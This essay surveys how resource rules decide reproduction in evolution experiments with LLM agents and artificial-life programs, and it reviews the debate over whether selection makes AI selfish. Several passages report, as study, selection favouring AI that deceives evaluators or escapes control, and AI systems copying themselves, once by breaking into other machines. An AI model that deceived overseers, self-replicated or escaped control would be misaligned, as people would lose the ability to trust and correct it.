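# Making reproduction depend on resources in agent evolution experiments

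## What it means to let resources decide who reproduces

Evolution by natural selection changes a population because some of its members leave more offspring than others. The process doesn't require DNA, and people have tried to run it on computers for almost as long as computers have existed. In the newest experiments, the population consists of LLM agents, which are large language models that act in a world through text or software tools. An agent reproduces when a program copies it with small changes. Usually the whole population shares the same underlying model, and a child inherits only its parent's prompt, the written instructions that describe what the model is and how it should behave.

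In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for selection. Members of the population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differential propagation). If twenty agents all had the same prompt, there would be no differences to select. If each child received a random prompt, it would not inherit whatever made its parent successful. And if a lottery picked the parents, the mix of prompts would change only by chance.

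Heredity asks for very little here. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that each generation need only resemble the one before it, so a company that imitates a rival's successful AI already meets the condition. Hendrycks rests this on the Price equation, a general description of how a trait changes in a population, which contains no reference to genes. In its usual form it reads

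Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)] / w̄

Here z is a trait, such as how readily an agent shares, w is the number of offspring an agent leaves, w̄ is the population average of w, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its children. The first term, a covariance, measures selection. A trait linked to having more offspring becomes more common, whatever the reason for the link. The second term, an average, measures any tendency of copying itself to shift the trait in one direction.

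An agent's fitness is the number of offspring it can expect to leave. Fitness results from the world's rules and implies nothing about what the agent wants. Hendrycks illustrates this with the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The behavior spread because flukes that did this left more offspring, not because any fluke intended it.

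### Two ways to pick the parents

An experimenter can choose which agents reproduce by scoring each one on a set task and having the program copy the best scorers. Karl Sims bred virtual creatures this way in 1994, as *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) describes. Their bodies and movements evolved together in a simulated fluid or on simulated ground, and Sims rewarded them for tasks such as moving forward or following a target.

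The experimenter can instead put something scarce into the world, such as compute, currency, food or territory, and let the agents live and breed on what they get. In Larry Yaeger's Polyworld, also from 1994, agents with small neural networks wandered over a plane, collected energy, fought and mated. Fighting was one way to get the energy they needed to survive and reproduce, and nobody scored them on how well they did it.

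In worlds of this second kind, an agent's holdings are its stock of the resource at a given moment. The reproduction rule determines births and deaths based on holdings. For example, a child might cost 100 coins, and an agent with no coins left might die. Most worlds also deduct upkeep from each agent's holdings every round, since otherwise an agent could survive forever without doing anything. Carrying capacity is the population that the world's resources or space can sustain. If 500 units of food arrive each round and upkeep is 5 units per agent, the world can feed at most 100 agents.

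A world can be zero-sum in resources but positive-sum in reproduction, or the reverse. Resources are zero-sum if the agents can only move them around, and positive-sum if the agents' actions can raise the total. Reproduction is zero-sum if one agent's extra children must displace another's, and positive-sum if they can add to the population.

In a world of ten plots of land with one agent on each, an agent can use 1 unit of grain to dig a ditch that brings its neighbour 3 more. Each ditch raises the total harvest by 2, so the world is positive-sum in resources. But every child needs a plot. If each generation of ten is replaced by the next ten, the average agent leaves exactly one child, whether the harvest is 30 units or 300, and an agent with three children has two that would otherwise have belonged to others. Digging a ditch leaves an agent with 1 unit less and gives 3 units to a neighbour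 that may compete with it for plots. If there were empty land and each child required 50 units of grain, the same ditch could add to the population. The simulated market in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) resembles the ten plots in that money enters from outside while the number of places stays at twenty.

### Why leave the winning behaviour open

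The reason to let resources decide who reproduces is to study misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what its makers or users intend. Suppose someone wants to know whether selection makes AI agents selfish. If the experimenter scores agents on cooperation and copies the highest scorers, cooperation will spread because the experimenter selected for it, and the same is true of scoring them on how much they grab. Under a resource rule, agents may gain resources by trading, by helping others who return the help, by stealing, or by living off their neighbours' work, and the experimenter can count descendants to see which of these works best in that world.

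This contrast is slightly too simple. A task score selects for whatever raises the score, which may differ from what the experimenter intended. In the model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), selection can favour systems that deceive their evaluators, even though humans control the function that allocates resources among AI systems.

Competition itself is also a concern. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that evolution plausibly gave humans some conflict-prone dispositions, including vengefulness, aggression and dishonesty, and that training in more competitive multi-agent settings could select for the same traits in machines. This is an argument from analogy, and researchers could test it in a simulated world where reproduction depends on resources.

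### The dispute over selfish AI

Most of this debate responds to an argument by Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may come to dominate AI development because companies and armies under pressure from rivals will adopt whatever works and drop the checks that slow it down. For example, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than an agent that must never break it, so it will usually do better, and firms will copy it. Careful developers do not solve the problem on their own, since others will build less scrupulous agents that outcompete theirs. Hendrycks grants that cooperation does evolve in some settings, such as among ants, but argues that AI development is not such a setting.

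In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, gave a related warning in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Breeding is not safe either, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect whether humans could control them, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which does. Any imperfect control over reproduction will also select for the ability to escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant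 bacteria.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this gets the present situation wrong. He and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that humans are domesticating AI, and that selection under human direction need not favour selfish traits. Boudry then replied to the April paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where it had appeared, and at greater length in an essay. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues had offered as a step towards an ecosystem. In it, coding agents rewrite themselves over many generations. Which agents reproduce depends largely on how well they do on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, and on a set of coding challenges. People chose both tests, so in the terms used above, the system runs on a task score.

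Müller and colleagues had objected that openly available models have no central breeder, since users, hobbyists and competitors all copy what suits them. Boudry answers that dogs and crops came about this way too, and that many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI converges on one selfish type. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich because people select AI for its usefulness to users, which should favor sycophancy, the opposite of dominance.

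*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) makes two points about who controls reproduction. First, breeders can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so tests will miss rare catastrophic failures. Second, AI systems have already copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, in one case by breaking into other machines. The paper concedes that evolution did not produce this ability, but argues that the ability makes an ecosystem possible.

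Boudry accepts the first point and adds that dog breeders worked for millennia under the same handicap. On deception, Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a system has interests of its own only where a feedback loop of differential replication makes its future numbers depend on what it does. Boudry thinks a deployed language model has no such stake and merely produces text that looks deceptive. But developers do keep and extend the models that evaluators like, which weakens this argument. If a model gains by misleading evaluators, as in Harris's theory, the breeding programme contains such a loop.

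Still, the two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Boudry agrees that AI reproducing in the wild would be dangerous, thinks it will probably happen some day, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides still disagree about how near that is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds for when a deployed system is evolvable enough to need controls, because the line between breeder and ecosystem is hard to govern without them.

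Both sides also assume that selection outside human control tends towards selfishness. In their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* article, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao deny that this tendency is the source of the danger. Pilgrim and colleagues count the article among the warnings about uncontrolled AI evolution, so Ramsey and Tao do not reject the danger itself. Evolution could cause harm without selfishness. For example, if every word of reasoning uses up an agent's resources, selection will favour agents that reason less, and their answers may become worthless even though no agent has taken anything from another.

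Part of the trouble is that Hendrycks uses "selfishness" for behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, *often* at the expense of others. Help that also benefits the helper can then count as selfish, and the claim that selection favours selfishness becomes nearly true by definition. An experiment needs narrower terms. A cooperative act benefits others, and it is costly when the actor gives up resources to perform it. A spiteful act harms the actor and harms another agent more. Under these definitions, which acts spread under a given reproduction rule is an open question that an experiment can answer by counting them.

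### Who writes the fitness function

Researchers in artificial life, which tries to create lifelike processes in software, wanted to drop task scores well before language models became a concern. They distinguish an explicit fitness function, a rule written in advance that decides who may reproduce, from implicit fitness, which emerges as organisms live and breed in their world. Taylor cites Norman Packard (1988) among those who argued that avoiding an explicit function is a key to open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new forms.

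Thomas Ray argued against having the simulator pick the parents in his 1991 description of Tierra, a world of self-copying programs in a shared block of computer memory. If the simulator picks them, its author must decide beforehand what counts as success, and the organisms cannot discover another way to succeed. "Such artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection," Ray wrote. He argued that organisms left to evolve freely would find ways of exploiting one another that no designer would think of. Tierra did produce parasites, short programs that could reproduce only with the help of longer ones.

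Taylor is sympathetic but points out how much the parasites depended on Ray's design. The programs' language allowed one program to search for code in its neighbour and run it. Without that feature there would have been no parasites, and other kinds of interaction never appeared because the language didn't permit them. Agents in Polyworld could do only a few things (move, turn, eat, mate, attack and a couple more), and evolution could not add others. Avida, a descendant of Tierra, is a mixed case, since its programs copy themselves but can do so faster by solving problems that the experimenter has chosen.

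Thomas Miconi (2008) raised the more basic objection that even where organisms reproduce themselves, the programmer must design some part of the reproduction process in advance. Taylor replies that how much must be designed depends on how the virtual world represents the boundary between organism and environment. This may answer the objection for some artificial life, but it does little to answer it for LLM agents. Their boundary is about as rigid as it could be, because a script outside the world reads the holdings, copies the prompt and starts the new agent.

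*An Evolving Ecosystems Approach to Generating Complex Agent Behaviour* (Pichler and Cañamero, 2007) drops the fitness function but acknowledges that some criterion for reproduction is still needed, because its agents do not copy themselves. Each agent gathers energy from sources that regrow at a constant rate, and one node in its neural network controls how much of that energy it moves into a separate store for reproduction. When the store passes a threshold, an imperfect copy of the agent appears near the parent and competes for the food around it. The energy an agent needs for upkeep rises with its body mass and with the number of nodes and links in its network. If the population falls below a set minimum, the program adds random new agents.

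Agents in that world are not scored, but its rules still reflect the designers' preferences. The energy an agent can hold grows with the square root of its mass, while the energy its motors use grows in direct proportion to its mass. An agent four times as heavy uses four times as much energy per push but can store only twice as much. A wider body absorbs food faster, which offsets some of this disadvantage. Even so, the pressure to stay light comes partly from the world's rules, although no one set it as a goal.

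Resource rules for LLM agents work the same way. Pilgrim and colleagues fairly describe their own market as "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function". When a resource replaces the task score, the designer still chooses how much of it a child and upkeep require, how much is supplied, which actions are possible, how many places there are, and where a newborn appears. A finding that selfish or cooperative agents won applies to the particular settings used.

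## Turning holdings into offspring: prices, shares and rankings

Most published worlds turn holdings into births and deaths by one of five procedures, or by some mixture of them.

The simplest way to turn holdings into offspring is to set a fixed price per child. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a world of LLM agents that eat, exchange messages and die of hunger or old age, an agent may use a set amount of its energy to create a new agent, which inherits its parent's personality traits with mutations. A fixed price is an absolute rule because the number of children an agent can have depends on its own holdings, not on other agents'.

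The program can instead fix the number of places in the next generation and fill them in proportion to holdings. An agent with a quarter of all the coins then has a one-in-four chance at each place. This rule is often called roulette-wheel selection. It is relative, so an agent's chances fall when others get richer, even if its own holdings stay the same.

Ranking is also relative. The program sorts the agents by holdings and copies the top k, regardless of how large the gaps between them are. In an experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues summarise, Vallinder and Hughes let the top half of a population of LLM agents survive each generation and advise the newcomers. In a tournament, the program ranks only a few agents, drawn at random, and copies the richest.

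Under minimal-criterion selection, every agent that reaches a minimum standard may reproduce, and exceeding it brings no extra offspring. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved mazes alongside neural networks that had to solve them. A network qualified by solving at least one maze, and a maze qualified if at least one network solved it. The mazes kept getting more complex even though, as *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) points out, nothing in the procedure pushed a network to improve on a maze it had already solved. The criterion can also be a level of holdings. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), agents reproduce if they keep their energy above an absolute threshold for a certain time, so a brief windfall isn't enough. They die if their energy drops below a minimum.

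The last procedure is to replace each agent that goes bankrupt with a copy of a rich one. This rule is mixed, because an agent's death depends on its own balance while its chance of becoming a parent depends on how that balance compares with everyone else's. Pilgrim and colleagues' market works this way, with parents drawn from the top five earners. So does the system in *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), where LLM agents bid for the right to take the next step on a task. The program deletes any agent whose wealth falls below zero and makes new agents by mutating the prompts of wealthy ones. It also makes new agents by amending the prompts of bankrupt ones, so bankrupt agents can leave descendants too.

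A rule can also mix an absolute threshold for births with competition for a fixed number of places. In *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023) simulate 1,000 agents that each divide on reaching 10 units of a resource. Each daughter replaces a randomly chosen agent, so the population size stays constant and a family grows only if its members divide faster than average.

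### Four agents under four rules

Suppose four agents hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 units. The table shows how many children each would leave, in that order, and how many each would leave if a good harvest doubled all their holdings.

| Rule | Holdings of 40, 30, 20, 10 | Holdings of 80, 60, 40, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 20 units per child | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Four places shared in proportion (expected children) | 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 | 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 |
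| Top half copied twice | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| One child for holding at least 20 units | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

At a fixed price, the good harvest raises the number of children from four to ten. It changes nothing when children are allocated by share or by rank, so under these two rules selection neither favors nor disfavors an act that makes everyone richer in the same proportion. The minimum standard helps only the poorest agent.

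Now suppose the richest agent can either earn 20 more units or destroy 20 units belonging to its rivals. Under the share rule, earning gives it 60 units out of 120, and destroying gives it 40 out of 80. Either way it has half of the total and expects two children instead of 1.6, so selection favours destroying as much as earning. Under the price rule, earning brings a third child, while destroying leaves the agent with the same 40 units and two children. Destroying therefore gains it nothing directly, though it could still benefit later if ruined rivals left more food or space behind.

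When offspring depend on shares, destroying other agents' resources helps a rich agent more than a poor one. If the poorest agent earns 20 units, it has 30 out of 120 and expects one child, but if it destroys 20 units held by others, it has 10 out of 80 and expects half a child. Under the ranking, the benefit of destruction depends on which agent is harmed. The agent with 20 units can reach the top half by earning 11 more or by destroying 11 of the 30 units held by the agent just above it, but harming the poorest agent would not raise its rank.

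Even under an absolute reproduction rule, an agent's income may depend on what others do. In *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection*, Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026) simulate simple moving agents that each produce a child after holding at least 20 units for 40 time steps in a row, regardless of what the others hold. But an agent can graze only while it moves more slowly than the population average, so how much it eats depends on how fast the others move.

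### What a child costs and who pays

Under a price rule, a parent spends holdings to reproduce, so it has to earn more to keep reproducing. Under a share or ranking rule, the parent usually spends nothing, and an agent that grew rich early can keep reproducing for as long as it keeps the money. In Chaturvedi and colleagues' world, the parent gives half of its holdings to the child, which delays the next birth and, they argue, prevents population explosions.

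When reproduction uses up resources, agents also have to decide when to reproduce. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), LLM agents could reproduce once they had 150 units of energy. Most did so close to that minimum, while others built up larger reserves first.

Early breeding is riskier when an agent loses nearly as much by reproducing as it must hold to qualify. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation of moral behaviour among LLM agents, an agent needs 12 health points to reproduce and loses 10. A parent that breeds as soon as it can is left with 2 points, and its child starts with 3. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), agents with small neural networks eat plants on a grid. An agent there needs 85 units of energy to reproduce and loses 30, so it has at least 55 left. Selection should act against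 early breeding much more strongly in the first simulation than in the second.

A child's starting holdings can differ from what its parent gives up. In *Why Are We Moral?*, 7 of the 10 points the parent gives up vanish at each birth. In the plant-eating world, the parent gives up 30 units and the child starts with 65, so every birth adds 35 units, almost the value of two plants. An experimenter who wants to know whether the agents' actions raise the total supply has to account for this difference, or units created by births will be mistaken for units the agents produced.

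A large endowment also postpones selection. In the market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged for output, each agent began with 1,000 coins, received 100 per answer and paid one coin per token (a word or piece of a word). Answers averaged about 309 tokens in the first round. A typical agent therefore lost about 209 coins a round and went bankrupt in the fifth, so a much shorter run would have shown almost no selection. Under a share rule, a large endowment also weakens selection. If everyone starts with 1,000 coins, an agent that earns 100 has a share only 10 percent larger than one that earns nothing, whereas a ranking would separate the two completely.

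The resources for a birth may also come from an agent other than the parent. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) evolves small self-copying programs, each with its own memory and energy. In one version, each instruction used energy from the program that ran it. In the other, the energy came from whichever program's memory the instruction used, and programs evolved that did their copying from inside a neighbour's memory, using the neighbour's energy for the birth. The paper calls this strategy mutualistic, which is accurate only if the neighbour does the same in return. Lineages from the first version took over in every test environment. Lineages from the second did so only if they had evolved with local spatial limits or very little energy.

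### Inheriting wealth and inheriting behaviour

A child may inherit its parent's behaviour, its parent's wealth, or both. Pilgrim and colleagues pass on the prompt but give each newcomer a fresh balance, so a prompt has to earn money again in every generation. In the experiments by Thomsen and Rasmussen and by Chaturvedi and colleagues, agents split their resources equally with their daughters.

Inherited wealth makes luck last longer. Two agents might have equally good prompts, but one starts next to a rich patch of food. If its children start rich, they too can breed early, and so can their children, so the prompt spreads although it is no better than the other one. In the Price equation this appears as a positive covariance between the trait and the number of offspring, just as it would if the prompt had caused the success. Fixed endowments confine most of this luck to one generation.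 They are therefore better for experiments that ask which behaviour earns more, though anyone studying dynasties would want wealth to pass down.

Experimenters can also choose whether a child inherits what its parent learned. Thomsen and Rasmussen compared agents that passed on what they learned during their lifetimes with agents that passed on only what they were born with, apart from random mutations. When learning used few resources, the population that passed it on adapted fastest, but when it used many, the agents that never learned did best. An LLM agent that passes its notes or memory to its child is like the first group, and its lineage can change much faster than it could through prompt mutation alone.

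### Upkeep, caps and the strength of selection

Without upkeep, a shortage of resources slows births but kills no agents. *Analytical models for well-mixed populations of cooperators and defectors under limiting resources* (2012) treats this case separately from one where agents also need the resource to survive. Upkeep selects for agents that gather resources steadily and, if it rises with activity, for agents that do less. In the plant-eating world of the 2024 kin-selection study, an agent loses 0.1 units every time step and another 1.0 for any action. A newborn that stands still can last about 650 time steps. A plant worth 20 units sustains about 18 time steps of walking, so an agent that regularly walks longer than that for each plant will starve.

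Qi and colleagues charge their agents a periodic rent, which gradually removes those that never win any work. On a set of mathematics problems, their original settings gave a mean accuracy of 43.9 percent. Raising the rent, raising the task rewards and lowering the task rewards each reduced the mean, to between 39.0 and 41.8 percent. High rent can bankrupt a useful specialist before a problem that needs it comes along.

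Caps on holdings limit how many children an agent can have from one success. *Why Are We Moral?* allows at most 40 health points, enough for three children in a row before the parent falls below the qualifying level. The kin-selection world allows 200 units, enough for four. An agent at its cap gains nothing by taking more, which weakens selection for greed among the richest agents and favours those that turn holdings into children promptly. Caps matter less when reproduction depends on rank, unless several agents reach the cap and tie.

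Selection is strong when small differences in holdings make large differences in offspring. Changing how holdings convert into offspring can, by itself, change which type of agent wins. Frankel, Pontius and colleagues (2014) simulated *E. coli* bacteria swimming towards food that might appear nearby or far away, in *Adaptability of non-genetic diversity in bacterial chemotaxis*. They kept the food intake the same and varied how much a cell needed to survive. With a low requirement and a gentle penalty for missing it, generalists that did fairly well at both distances did best. With a high requirement and a steep penalty, a mixture of specialists did better, because doing fairly well at both distances no longer kept a cell alive.

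Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, varied the strictness of a minimum standard for reproduction. Their creatures reproduce by planting themselves where the colours on the ground match their own bodies closely enough. The researchers divided the possible body colours into 216 categories and followed each run for up to 350,000 reproductions. When the required match was 95 percent, runs reached an average of 51 categories. At 87.5 percent they reached about 178, and at 75 percent all of them. With no standard, the population also reached every category, but since even creatures that never planted got offspring, the ability to plant eventually disappeared and the world stopped changing. Under every standard, the share of creatures that qualified rose as they got better at meeting it, so a strict standard did not always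 mean that few qualified. Soros and colleagues expect these results to carry over to worlds where the standard is simply to survive and breed, which is plausible, although their own world deliberately leaves out competition.

### Combining a resource world with a task

An experimenter may want agents that can support themselves and perform a useful task. The easy way is to reward the task with the resource, as Pilgrim and colleagues and Qi and colleagues do, so that task performance affects reproduction only through holdings. The alternative is to let the world determine which agents get a chance to reproduce, then select among them by task performance.

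*Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014) takes the second route with a system called MONEE. It simulates 100 small wheeled robots in an arena scattered with red and green pucks. Each robot carries a genome, a list of numbers that sets the connections in its neural network. After a lifetime of about 2,000 time steps, the robot stops and becomes an "egg" for 200 steps. Robots that come close to the egg send it their genomes and a count of the pucks they have collected. The egg then uses these counts to select one genome, mutates it and starts a new life with it. To reproduce, a robot must therefore both reach eggs and collect pucks.

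The puck counts work as credits, but the parent doesn't use them up. It transmits a copy to the egg and can use the same credits at the next one. No fixed number of credits guarantees offspring. MONEE instead sets an exchange rate between the two tasks. Each egg adds up the credits it has received for each colour and gives more weight to the scarcer colour. If its visitors had collected 90 green pucks and 10 red ones in total, a red puck would count for about nine green. The egg then ranks the genomes by their weighted totals and favours the higher ranks, so a robot's chance of becoming a parent depends on how it compares with the other robots that happened to pass by that egg, not with the whole population.

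Over 64 repeats, robots under MONEE collected far more pucks than robots in a control where eggs chose genomes at random. Both groups spread their genomes at roughly 40 transmissions per 1,000 steps, so the task did not interfere with reproduction. The exchange rate made no significant difference as long as robots could collect both colours freely. When Haasdijk and colleagues slowed down robots that mixed colours, most populations without the exchange rate came to collect almost only one colour, while those with it still collected both. The exchange rate failed to prevent specialisation once the pressure to specialise became very strong. Making green pucks worth 100 times as much as red ones had only a modest effect, presumably because green credits became more plentiful and the exchange rate then reduced their value.

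Haasdijk and colleagues also report that halving the robots' lifetime raised the selection pressure for collecting pucks by orders of magnitude. They measured this pressure by the p-value of a test linking pucks to offspring within fixed time intervals. Shorter lives put more robots into each interval, and a larger sample lowers the p-value even if the link is no stronger. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the link between offspring and distance travelled changed much less.

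Collecting pucks didn't endanger the robots in these experiments. Haasdijk (2015) later studied tasks that conflict with survival, in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*. *Understanding Environmental Influence in an Open-Ended Evolutionary Algorithm* reports that the task exerted more selection pressure than the environment. A hybrid can therefore turn back into an ordinary task score if the credits are weighted too heavily.

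### How the rules fail

An absolute rule leads to extinction if a child requires too many resources or upkeep is too high. Deaths exceed births for several lifetimes, and the average age rises as fewer young agents join. Designers often guard against extinction. Chaturvedi and colleagues keep five immortal agents in every run, and Pichler and Cañamero's program adds random newcomers when numbers get low. These safeguards can hide the failure because the population graph recovers each time. The failure still shows in the family records, because everyone alive then descends from an immortal or a recent newcomer.

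If having a child takes too few resources, the population grows very quickly. The agents in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* grew in number exponentially over 200 steps with abundant food, and hardly any died. This soon becomes expensive with LLM agents, because each one needs its own model calls. Experimenters usually cap the population, as in the plant-eating world, which allows 2,500 agents. But once a population reaches its cap, an agent with enough resources for a child must wait for another to die, and the order in which the program checks the agents may determine which one reproduces. In the data, the population stays exactly at the cap, births match deaths, and the number of rich agents without children grows.

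Share and ranking rules avoid both problems because the program fills the same number of places whatever happens. But the least poor agents in a starving population still become parents, so experimenters need to track total holdings as well as population size.

Relative rules are more prone to early takeover, in which one founder's descendants fill the population before the alternatives have been properly tested. An absolute birth rule with a fixed population carries the same risk. In Thomsen and Rasmussen's standard setup, only about a tenth of the founders could gather any resources, and in the plotted run without learning, one family out of 1,000 came to dominate. Its members were better at gathering, but most of their competitors had been eliminated at the start.

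Takeover can be measured by the number of founding families still alive and the share of the population in the largest. Some families die out even without selection. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced two of their twenty agents each round with copies of others, choosing both at random, an average of only 6.7 founding families survived 25 rounds, and the largest made up 32 percent of the population. In the market that charged for tokens, an average of 1.3 survived and the largest made up 93 percent, although turnover was almost the same at 1.99 agents per round. Random replacement alone therefore can't explain the takeover. A single run isn't enough to tell whether the winning family had a better prompt or a lucky start. If luck decided the winner, different runs should end with different behaviour, but token use fell in all ten.

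## Using compute as the resource

Every digital agent already uses compute, so an experimenter can make it scarce instead of inventing a resource such as food or money. Compute includes processor time, which is the number of instructions a computer carries out for an agent, and memory, which is the space that holds the agent's code or notes. For LLM agents, the usual unit is the token, but model size also matters because a model with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) does more arithmetic for each token.

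Agents can't save processor time. A program that wastes its turn on the processor loses it, so all the program has is the rate at which it receives processor time. With tokens, experimenters usually give an LLM agent an account, in energy or dollars, and deduct from it for each model call. The agent can save what is in the account, give it away or run out.

### Processor time and memory in Tierra

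Thomas Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, made both processor time and memory scarce. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray likens processor time to energy and memory to living space. A run starts with one hand-written program of 80 instructions in a block of memory called the "soup", which holds about 60,000 instructions. The program finds its own beginning and end, obtains a second block of memory its own size, copies itself there one instruction at a time and splits off the copy. The first copy takes 839 processor steps and each later one 813. After about 400,000 steps, the soup holds about 375 programs and is 80 percent full.

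Two routines in Tierra's operating system control births and deaths. The slicer runs each program in turn for a short time. The reaper starts removing programs when memory fills to a set level, such as 80 percent. Newborns join the bottom of the reaper's queue, and it always removes the program at the top. A program moves up the queue when it makes an error, and it can move down by correctly executing either of two difficult instructions. How fast a program breeds therefore depends on processor time, and when it dies depends on crowding, age and mistakes.

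The experimenter can make the length of each turn proportional to the program's size raised to a power, p, which Ray calls the slicer power. Copying takes about ten steps per instruction, so the cost of a copy grows in proportion to the size of the program, L. The rate at which a program reproduces then varies as

L^p / L = L^(p−1)

The table compares a program of 40 instructions with one of 80.

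| Slicer power p | Length of turn, 40 against 80 | Rate of copying, 40 against 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 |

These differences compound. If p is 0 and memory still has room, the short program doubles its numbers twice in the time the long one takes to double once. If both start in equal numbers, there are 1,024 short programs for every long one by the time the long program has doubled ten times. The exponent p therefore determines whether selection favours small programs, large ones or neither.

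Ray's runs followed this pattern, with genomes shrinking to as few as 22 instructions when the slicer favoured small programs and growing to more than 23,000 in one run when it favoured large ones. The size-neutral setting was less predictable. Populations stayed near 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then shifted within one or two million steps to sizes of roughly 400 to 800. A neutral slicer removes the direct reward for being small or large, but longer programs can still outcompete shorter ones if their code works better.

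Efficiency is an advantage at any slicer power. The 22-instruction program copied itself in 146 steps instead of 839, which is 5.75 times faster. Its shorter length explains a factor of about 3.6. The remaining factor of 1.6 came from doing less work for each instruction copied, which would have helped a program of any size. In another long run, a program evolved a way to double its share of the processor time. Anyone who uses compute as a resource should check that agents can't change their own allowance.

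### Saving code by using a neighbour's

A program can also become shorter by leaving out code that its neighbours have. One mutation in Tierra's original program makes it measure its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80. Its offspring lack the copying routine and use a neighbour's instead. These parasites run it on their own processor time, and they harm their hosts only by competing with them. When hosts become rare, the parasites' searches for a copying routine fail. The errors move the parasites up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover.

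Some programs did take processor time from others. Ray's "hyper-parasites" had a full copying routine, but when a parasite ran it, control never returned to the parasite, which then spent its processor time copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction. The closely related programs that remained evolved into 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only next to similar neighbours, because each one's code jumped into a neighbour's code, which then returned control to it. Ray suggests that this cooperation spread because it allowed programs to be 24 percent smaller than the original. Cheats of only 27 instructions then settled between the cooperators and captured control as it passed from one to another.

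Pressure to be short led to free-riding, theft and cooperation in the same world. Parasites also kept more kinds of host alive. Ray started a community with 20 sizes of host, and after 30 million steps only the eight smallest remained. When Ray repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

### Paying for computations in Avida

Tierra's slicer takes no account of what a program computes. Avida adds a payment for set computations, which Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), describe in detail. Energy comes in units that each run one instruction. Every organism receives units in proportion to the length of its genome, which is equivalent to a slicer power of 1. It can then multiply that income by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of bits. The simplest functions double its income.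 The hardest, EQU, which marks the positions where two strings match, multiplies it by 32. An organism can earn each reward once in its lifetime, and the rewards multiply each other:

fitness = (genome length / units used in one life cycle) × (product of rewards)

An organism that uses 500 units to copy itself might begin to use another 100 to perform a function that doubles its income. If its length stays the same, the first factor falls by a sixth and the second doubles, so it reproduces 1.67 times as fast. An organism that performs all nine functions multiplies its income by 2^25, or about 34 million. With rewards that large, the compute used to run extra code hardly matters. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, the winning genome grew from 50 instructions to 83 and performed all nine functions.

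The rewards strongly influenced what evolved. EQU appeared in 23 of 50 populations, and in 20 of those the mutation that produced it would have been harmful without the reward for EQU.

In that version of Avida, an organism receives the same reward for a function no matter how many others perform it. Cooper and Ofria changed this in 2002 by tying each task to a limited resource that organisms use up. According to a review, *Digital Evolution for Ecology Research* (2021), this change alone was enough to produce a stable community of different types. The reward for a task falls as more organisms perform it, so rare specialists have an advantage that shrinks as they become common. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence.

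*Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* (2013) gives the figures needed to calculate how quickly the reward falls in one such environment. In each unit of time, 100 units of a resource flow in and 1 percent of the stock drains away, so an unused stock settles at 10,000 units. Each use takes 0.25 percent of the stock, which is 25 units at that level. If organisms together use the resource four times per unit of time, the stock settles at about 5,000 units and each use yields 12.5. At 36 uses, the stock settles at about 1,000 units and each use yields 2.5.

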